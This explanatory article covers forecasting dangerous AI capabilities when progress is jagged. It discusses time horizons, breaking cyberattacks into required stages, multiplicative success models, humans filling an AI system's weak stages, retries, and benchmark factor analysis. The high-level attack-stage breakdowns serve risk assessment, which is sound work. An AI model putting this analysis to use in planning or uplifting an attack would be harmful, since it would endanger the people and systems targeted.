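# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities When Progress Is Uneven Across Tasks

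## Uneven progress and the forecasts it makes difficult

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will become able to do things that could cause severe harm, early enough for developers and governments to prepare. Most attention goes to attacks on computer systems, help with making biological weapons, and AI research done with little human involvement, which could speed up progress on everything else. Forecasters largely rely on projecting the trend in successive models' test scores to estimate when it will reach a level that matters. This is difficult because AI systems improve unevenly. A model can reach expert level on one task and fail at another that looks no harder, and training that raises one score may leave the other unchanged.

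A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause or substantially enable severe harm, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing the code to exploit it. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model has such an ability or is close to having it. For example, a tester might put the model in a sealed copy of a company's network and record how far it breaks in. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A company might decide to add filters and monitor use more closely before releasing any model that can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Tests cannot always show whether a model has reached a threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards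 to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

The *time horizon* of a model is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues give figures from 2025, when the best systems had a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate and about 25 minutes at 80%. Later models have gone well past both. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking time horizons as one of several indicators. They also observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but measuring longer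 ones requires people to write longer tasks. The figures above describe software engineering, and projections for other fields are scarce.

### Where the term "jaggedness" comes from

The usual term for this unevenness, "jagged," goes back to a spring 2023 experiment on management consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with the Boston Consulting Group, and 758 of its consultants completed the study. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The results don't describe any current system, but the design shows what the researchers meant by "jagged."

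Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts. They ran two experiments on different people. In one, 385 consultants developed ideas for new products through 18 tasks that called for creativity, analysis and persuasive writing. In the other, 373 consultants worked on a business problem using figures and interviews with customers and company staff, and their recommendation could be right or wrong.

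On the product tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than the control group, and the quality of their work was more than 40% higher (about 32% in the later published version of the study). On the business problem, however, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Both kinds of task resembled the firm's ordinary work, and neither looked obviously harder. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore described the limit of the model's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside it and others of similar apparent difficulty outside. They added that a single piece of work may contain tasks on both sides.

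The 19-point gap needs careful interpretation because the researchers deliberately chose a business problem they expected GPT-4 to fail on, and they had trouble finding one. Ethan Mollick, a member of the team, writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that they chose a problem where the model's blind spots would lead it to give a wrong but convincing answer. The experiment is good evidence that such tasks existed in everyday professional work in 2023, but it doesn't show how common they were.

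*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) has since given the word a more exact meaning. It defines a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the one usual in people, and proposes an index that expresses the difference as one number. People are uneven too, so a model with the same pattern as a human population would count as smooth. This baseline suits forecasting because intuitions about which skills go together come from experience with people. Anyone who can prove a theorem can presumably also count the cups on a table. The same inference has long been unsafe for machines. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is the observation that high-level reasoning takes a machine relatively little computation compared with perception.

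### Unevenness in late 2026

Three years of rapid progress have not removed the problem. On 24 November 2026, a group at Google released a test of 544 questions that most people should find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

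On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When success required being right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Requiring several successes accounts for part of the drop, since four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only about 89% of the time. Smaller and older models can do much worse on this measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

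The most relevant of these measures depends on the hazard. An attacker who can retry without penalty needs only one success in many attempts. An operation with many steps and no second chance has to succeed at every step, so the consistent score is a closer guide to when it becomes feasible. A forecast based on single attempts would predict that date too early.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. *StateSight* (2026), which tests how well models reconstruct a spatial arrangement from an image, similarly found that more errors came from misreading the picture than from any other cause, including faulty reasoning about it. Weak visual perception might matter a good deal for a model guiding someone through laboratory work, but hardly at all for one writing attack code.

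As with the consultants' business problem, the way the researchers chose the questions limits what the scores can show. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting question that at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they kept it only if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. A test built this way is good at finding failures on easy tasks, but it cannot measure how common they are. It does establish that such failures persist alongside very high ability. The paper contrasts them with the year's successes in mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

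### Why one score cannot date every hazard

If all abilities rose together, a forecaster could build one index of general ability, work out the value at which each hazard becomes possible, and project when the index would reach it. Cyberattacks, help with weapons and automated research would each have a different threshold on that index. A new test would make the projected dates more precise without changing the method.

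When a model's abilities improve at different rates, a strong average score may hide a missing skill. A harmful project might require writing good code, doing good chemistry and correctly reading an instrument's display. A model that excels at code and chemistry but misreads the display will fail despite its high average, so a forecast based on that average will predict the danger too early. Such a forecast could equally be too late, because a model that is mediocre at most tasks but expert at finding software flaws could do serious damage long before its average looked alarming.

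Morris and colleagues are concerned mainly with that danger. They argue that forecasters who track only the floor of general ability, the level a model reaches across all tasks, can be surprised when one skill advances far ahead of the rest. For example, a sudden advance in automated discovery of software vulnerabilities could compromise power grids or banks before anyone had strengthened the defences. They still think the floor matters, because raising it makes dangerous specialisms more likely to appear, and because complex attacks usually combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of a field rather than depending on one narrow skill. They also allow that a very jagged model may pose less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities, because it still needs people to make up for what it lacks.

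A gap in a model's abilities protects against misuse only if no person, other software or second model can easily fill it. A model that cannot count steaming mugs is hardly held back if its user can count them for it, and a user with bad intentions will do so willingly.

The effect of uneven progress on a forecast therefore depends on which skills the harm requires. The forecast date should be later if the harm requires a skill in which models lag and that nobody can easily supply from elsewhere, and earlier if it requires only skills in which models are ahead of their general level. Often the forecaster cannot tell which case applies, and should then widen the range of dates around the same centre. Much of the disagreement over particular hazards is about which of these adjustments the evidence supports.

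### Now, next, and with a person's help

Discussions of AI risk easily confuse three questions that each need separate evidence: what a model can do now, what the next model will do, and what a person can do with a model's help.

A successful test shows that a current model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt or allowed too little computing time. *Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Bengio and colleagues point out that performance depends heavily on the test examples and prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

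A model's failures are even weaker evidence about its successor. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a failed test describes one model on one date, whereas an ability that a model has shown remains good evidence because its successors build on it. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, shows how quickly a limitation can become outdated. Its makers designed it as a test on which ordinary people beat the best models, and the human average was 83.7%, though from a sample of only nine. On their website, they have since crossed out the claim that people do better. Morris and colleagues give another example from ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%.

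The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam may disappear just as fast. A forecast that relies on them to delay some hazard needs a reason to expect them to last, beyond the fact that they exist today. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness itself will persist, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome its relative weaknesses. Jaggedness could persist even as old gaps close, if new ones open elsewhere.

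*Uplift* is how much better a person performs with AI help than without it. The consultant experiment measured uplift, which was negative on the business problem, while Humanity's First Exam measured models working alone. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well people perform with it. They also describe a study in which experienced programmers using the AI tools of the time took 19% longer on complex coding tasks, while developers believed that AI was making them more productive. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for a controlled comparison. The distinction between uplift and what a model can do alone also affects what a threshold should refer to. A threshold for biological weapons may concern what a novice can do with a model, while one for automated AI research concerns what the model can do without human help.

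When progress is uneven, a forecaster starts by breaking the hazard into the tasks it requires, then looks for test scores that predict success on those tasks and checks whether skill carries over to untested ones. Projecting a date for each task and combining the dates into one forecast is worthwhile only after these steps. The forecaster can check the steps against evidence from 2025 and 2026 on cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and can roughly estimate the margin of error from the record of earlier forecasts. Finally, the forecaster sets the test results that should trigger safeguards, leaving enough time to put the safeguards in place.

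## Breaking a dangerous ability into the tasks it requires

Forecasters split a broad ability, such as carrying out a ransomware attack, into stages, or *component tasks*, that must all succeed before the harm can happen. The *bottleneck* is the component task whose low success rate limits overall success.

The forecaster first names the actor and the harm. A criminal gang extorting a small firm and an intelligence service sabotaging a power grid start with different skills, so they need different help from an AI system. The forecaster then lists the stages of the attack in general terms. Ransomware attackers have to get into a network, spread to the machines that matter, copy or lock the data, and collect the payment. They have to complete every stage, but there may be more than one way to complete it. For example, an attacker can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a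 flaw in a server. Finally, the forecaster marks every stage that a person, ordinary software or a second AI model could take over.

### From test scores to probabilities

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) make this procedure quantitative. They describe each scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, these categories give 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents and plausibility. They calculate a scenario's expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate these factors first for attackers without useful AI, then for attackers with increasingly capable AI systems.

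In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups, and keep only those whose failure would defeat the attack.

The researchers used two benchmarks to link the stages to test scores. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five. For each task, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given stage if they used an AI system for which this was the hardest task it could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten.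 The answers give a rough curve from benchmark performance to stage probability, which forecasters can use for systems that don't exist yet.

Breaking an ability into tasks takes a lot of expert time. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used a language model playing five different cybersecurity specialists for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

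The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In explaining their estimates, the simulated experts often identified a narrow bottleneck. For sabotage of large infrastructure sites, they thought AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Murray and colleagues offer the figures as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

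This way of reading test scores relies on the assumption that a system that solves a hard task can also solve easier ones, and it encourages experts to infer broader abilities from the hardest task solved. Both inferences are unsafe when progress is uneven. The two benchmarks also have no tasks in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so the experts had to extrapolate from a different kind of skill for stages that depend on it.

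Estimates for biological weapons are based on even less evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological risk have to reason about attacks that have not occurred.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) scores an AI system by how much it reduces an attacker's costs along typical attack sequences. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework counts any step that takes at least 10% of the total resources as a bottleneck. Measuring cost can reveal changes that success rates miss, because attackers may already be able to complete a stage but find it too expensive to attempt often.

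### When every stage has to succeed

If an attack has n stages and all of them must succeed, the probability that a single attempt works is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of succeeding at one stage, given success at the earlier ones. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used probabilities of this kind. It split one of them into the chance that attackers get access to the AI capability and the chance that they succeed once they have it.

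Suppose an AI system succeeds 90% of the time at each of four stages of an attack and 20% of the time at the fifth. The table shows how different changes affect the whole attack.

| Situation | Four strong stages | Weak stage | Average | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 each | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| The weak stage improves | 0.9 each | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| One strong stage improves | 0.99, others 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
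| A person does the weak stage | 0.9 each | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The attack fails almost seven times in eight, even though the average at the start looks high. Perfect performance at the four strong stages would only raise overall success to 0.2, because overall success is the product of the stages' success rates and can't exceed the lowest of them. The forecast should therefore barely change when a system improves at something it already did well.

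The formula also shows how gradual gains can produce an abrupt change in danger. Suppose the weak stage starts at 0.01 and the other four improve from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of completing the attack rises from about 0.06% to 0.7%, but a tester who runs the whole attack 20 times will probably see no successes either before or after. If the weak stage then improves to 0.8, the chance jumps to 52%, partly because the other four stages had already improved.

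Overall success can rise sharply even when no single stage is a bottleneck. In a chain of ten equally hard stages, raising the success rate at each stage from 0.5 to 0.7 increases overall success from 0.1% to only 3%, but raising it to 0.9 increases overall success to 35%. The number of successful attacks may rise even more sharply, since more attackers are likely to try something that usually works. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out this effect.

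Testing each stage separately reveals progress that end-to-end tests miss, but partial success is hard to interpret. A system that narrowly fails every component task may look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such a system could plausibly reach the required level by learning from instructions and examples during use.

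Splitting a task into too many stages can make the estimate too low. If experts are reluctant to give any step a probability above 0.9, splitting one stage into ten will cap its estimated chance of success at about 35%, even if the true chance is higher. Murray and colleagues split stages until an expert can estimate each one, and leave out steps that are helpful but not necessary. They stop splitting when listing particular methods would introduce more error than asking for one judgement about the whole stage.

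### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Researchers who design tests for people distinguish two ways in which skills can combine. In a *compensatory* model, success is likely if either skill is high. In a *non-compensatory* model, it is likely only if both are, as *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains. With two skills a and b and difficulties d, simple versions are:

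- compensatory: P = σ(a + b − d)
- non-compensatory: P = σ(a − d₁) × σ(b − d₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a is 3, b is −1 and all the difficulties are zero, the compensatory formula gives 0.88 and the non-compensatory formula gives 0.26.

A forecaster who averages scores across tests and projects the average forward is assuming that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable within a stage, where a system that remembers the answer doesn't need to work it out. It makes less sense across required stages, since excellent malware is no use to an attacker who can't get it onto the target's network.

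In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds, using up to three ways of answering, and fitted compensatory and non-compensatory formulas to the results. The formula with two non-compensatory skills best balanced fit and simplicity. It correctly predicted 86.1% of answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7% for the formula with two compensatory skills, which did no better than a formula with a single skill.

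One of the two skills, working out whether an action is possible and what it would change, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other, working out which situations are reachable and which ones every successful plan must pass through, hardly improved. A rising overall score could therefore hide a bottleneck that was not improving. However, the difference in accuracy is small, and the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may not share the weakness.

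### When someone else supplies the missing skill

The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) gives a simple formula for people and AI working together. For each task, take whichever success rate is higher, the person's or the AI system's, and then multiply the results:

P = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

where h is the person's success rate and a the system's. Take the system from the table and pair it with someone who succeeds at the four technical stages 30% of the time but at the remaining, practical stage 90% of the time. Working alone, the person completes the attack less than 1% of the time and the system 13% of the time. Together they complete it 59% of the time. A test of either one alone would give little hint of this.

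The formula overstates how easily work can be divided. *On Jaggedness* notes that some jobs are hard to break into separate tasks. The gains will be limited if each part that can be handed over mixes things the system does well with things it does badly. Both partners also have to know which of them is better at each task.

A stage that the AI system performs poorly may be a bottleneck for some actors but not others. A state laboratory employs people with practical skills that a lone novice lacks, so the same gap in the system's abilities could stop the novice without affecting the laboratory. For each actor, the forecaster should use the success rate of the system or the best available helper at each stage, whichever is higher. If no weak stage remains, the forecast should be earlier than one based on tests of the system alone.

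### Long tasks as chains of short ones

The same reasoning can apply within a single long task. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the work. Success then falls exponentially with the length of the task:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the agent's time horizon at 50% success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the probability of success. One explanation is that a long task consists of many small ones in sequence, and an agent that fails at any of them seldom recovers.

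Ord drew on data from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The formula predicts that an agent's horizon at 80% success will be about a third as long as its horizon at 50%, and that its 99% horizon will be about a seventieth as long. METR's own analysis, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a somewhat larger gap, with 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth as long as the 50% ones.

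If the formula holds, the forecast date depends heavily on the reliability required. Using the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, Ord calculated that agents would complete tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first completed them half the time.

A task's length is an imperfect measure of how many chances there are to fail at it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests the same exponential formula on a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. It notes that one correct insight can often replace a long derivation.

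Ord revised his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life formula predicts, and worse on short ones.

That conclusion is now in doubt too. A curve of success against task length combines easy and hard tasks, which can make the failure rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the successes at greater lengths are mostly on easy ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves can't show whether the rate within a task is constant, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be exactly as hard as succeeding once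 at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice at the short task should be easier.

Zhao finds no evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggest a rising one. In the second release, this pattern disappears when the analysis includes only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people. All the results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

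The exponential formula is still a useful rule of thumb for task lengths near an agent's 50% horizon, but it is much less reliable far from there. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A forecast for a hazard that requires very high reliability should therefore have a wide range of dates.

### Where the multiplication can go wrong

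Multiplying separately measured success rates is correct only if the stages are independent. Suppose an AI system gets past each of two stages on 20% of targets. If success at one stage is unrelated to success at the other, it gets past both on 4% of targets. If it succeeds against the same badly defended companies at both stages, it gets past both on 20%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this example, in which a shared hidden cause makes a two-stage attack as likely to succeed as either stage alone.

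Testers can detect dependence between stages by running the whole sequence and comparing its success rate with the product of the success rates for each stage. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a different purpose. The researchers measure skills such as estimating the heights of blocks, use them to predict how well an agent should do at building a tower, and compare that prediction with how well it does. Simulated networks called cyber ranges allow a similar test for cyberattacks. If whole attacks succeed more often than the product predicts, success at the different stages probably has a shared cause. If they succeed less often, something may be going wrong between stages, perhaps because testers started each stage from a tidier position than a real attack would reach.

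*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends representing such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. New evidence about one stage then changes the estimates for related stages. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), presents this approach and SaferAI's as the two main methods in a field that is still small. SaferAI already uses simple Bayesian networks, in which each stage depends on the one before it and on the benchmark score.

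Retries can matter even more than dependence, because the product of the success rates describes only a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the effect of retries depends on how much progress a failure erases. In an attack with four stages, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker might have 40 tries in total, each at one stage. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is about 0.3%. If the attacker keeps the stages already passed, it is about 58%.

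The same test results can therefore support very different conclusions. Suppose a system fails all ten tests at each of four stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk of a completed attack stays below 1% for up to 169 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only up to 10 tries if progress is permanent.

These calculations treat repeated tries as independent, which they often aren't. According to figures Zhao cites from METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent tries. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again in the same way, so a plot of success against the number of tries would flatten early. Attackers can also change their approach between tries. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited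 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first try and all of them given several tries.

Attackers can also avoid the weak stage. If an attack has a 13% chance of succeeding by one route, adding a second, independent route that works 40% of the time raises the chance to 48%. A forecast based on the first route's bottleneck would then predict the danger too late. SaferAI's cyber models assume that an attack fails if any listed stage fails, so one real attack that succeeds without a listed stage would show that the stage is optional. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that an AI's failure on a task in a safety test is reassuring only if the harm is impossible without the ability to do that task. They think evaluators might be able to establish this for human attackers, whose methods experts can study. It is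 much harder to establish for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that no person would consider.

The hardest error to detect is a missing route. Murray and colleagues set the probability of unlisted routes to zero for simplicity. They acknowledge that their scenarios favour familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent using AI-driven worms against self-driving vehicles. They argue that this is acceptable when looking 12 months ahead, but it is harder to justify in a longer forecast. For common crimes, forecasters could detect the omission by finding incidents that match none of the listed routes. For harms that have never happened, the best available check may be to ask an independent team, which hasn't seen the list, to reach the outcome in a safe simulation by any means. If the team finds a new route, the forecaster should add it and estimate its stages. If it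 doesn't, the forecaster should still leave some probability for routes that nobody has thought of.

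## How closely scores on different tests move together

There are usually fewer available tests than component tasks. Forecasters have to predict performance on an untested task from other scores, often a general average. This works only to the extent that scores on different tests rise and fall together across models. Most researchers who have measured this find that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores. Part of the correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, which is easy to mistake for a link between particular skills.

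### Unevenness compared with people

For each task, the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose expresses the model's score as a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. The researchers cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't swamp the others. The index J is the standard deviation of the capped values over all N tasks:

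J = √[ Σ(z − z̄)² / N ]

where z̄ is their mean. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below, has an index of 0.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests: AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
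| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on both tests and also smoother, because it gained more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer this comparison as an illustration of the method, and it can't support much more. With two tests, the index is half the distance between the two z-values. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 marks in mathematics, so nearly all the room for improvement was in the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47, because a perfect score is further above the human average on one test than on the other.

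The indices also depend on which people set the baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from competitors, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary sample. If the mathematics baseline came from average adults instead, and this raised both models to the cap of 3, their indices would be 2.01 and 1.27.

More tests would make the index steadier, but it would still describe one model at one date. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above people in chemistry and one below them in reading images, and each later release gains the same amount in both. All these models would be very jagged, but a forecaster could predict the image score perfectly from the chemistry score. Unevenness relative to people is therefore a poor guide to how well one test predicts another, which has to be measured across many models.

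### Correlation, components and factors

The usual measure is the *correlation* between two tests, written r. It is 1 if the models' scores on the two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is about half when r is 0.7. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the models, which helps when many scores bunch together near the top or bottom of a test.

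*Principal component analysis* summarises many tests at once. It first rescales every test to the same average and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across models, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variation:

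(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in their standardized scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain 10% in a very large sample and more in a small one, where chance produces some correlation.

*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where scores come from. In the simplest version, a model's score on test j is

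x_j = λ_j × g + u_j

where g is an ability that all the tests draw on, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly test j draws on it, and u_j is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. Here g is the *general factor*. If it is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If two coding tests correlate much more strongly than their loadings imply, the analysis needs a second factor.

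The number of factors researchers keep depends partly on convention. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data with the same number of models and tests. Small random datasets contain strong chance patterns, so this rule tends to leave few factors when few models are available.

Both methods discard the level of the scores when they rescale them, so two tests can correlate perfectly even if models pass one years before the other. A strong general factor therefore makes the lag between tasks more predictable but doesn't remove it.

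### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word of ordinary text) accounted for 82% of the variation, although the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly by the usual statistics.

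The three factors also responded differently to training. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on next-word prediction (−0.50), so gains in one ability can evidently come with losses in another. Later collections of tests mostly leave out next-word prediction, which removes one of the clearest exceptions to a general factor.

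A larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) covered 591 models and 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that they found one dominant factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and suggested calling it general achievement rather than general intelligence.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, went further and used such components for prediction. They analysed 77 models without instruction tuning. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard test scores, and the first three for about 97%. The researchers interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they fitted a curve from these components to scores on tests of AI agents, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores. Programming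 contributed most to the prediction, which a forecaster using the general component alone would have missed.

These models are long out of date, but the pattern has persisted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

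The same study shows how much the answer depends on the choice of tests. The researchers also gave ten models a new set of tests adapted from clinical psychology. The overall score on these tracked the general average closely, with a correlation of 0.86. One of the tests, a set of abstract pattern puzzles presented as images, barely correlated with the general average (0.09) but correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles (0.87, from six models). With ten models or fewer, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result is still weak evidence that the general factor is so strong partly because the popular benchmarks are so alike, and a hazard may require skills that none of them covers.

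### One index for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a coding test is only slightly better than a mathematics test at predicting how models will rank on another coding test.

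This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but it is enough to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

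The index also allows for lags, because each benchmark has its own difficulty, D. If two benchmarks depend on the same capability, C, but one is harder, the index predicts that models will pass the harder one later, by an amount that depends on how fast C is rising. Within the index, moving a forecast earlier or later means changing D for the hazardous task. The scatter of real scores around the curve is a reason to widen the forecast's range.

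In one test of the index, Ho and colleagues used it to predict the time horizons that METR had measured. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median across 18 benchmarks was 62%. Combining tests clearly helped, but the models in the check came from the same years as those in the fit, so a shared upward trend could explain much of the index's success.

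The second test was a backtest, a forecast made from old data and compared with what happened next. Extending the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the most capable models of the following year. The researchers attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which appeared just after the cut-off. They chose that date because it was hard for the method. Over the whole period, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the trend was fitted as a line with one bend, the pace nearly doubled in April 2024.

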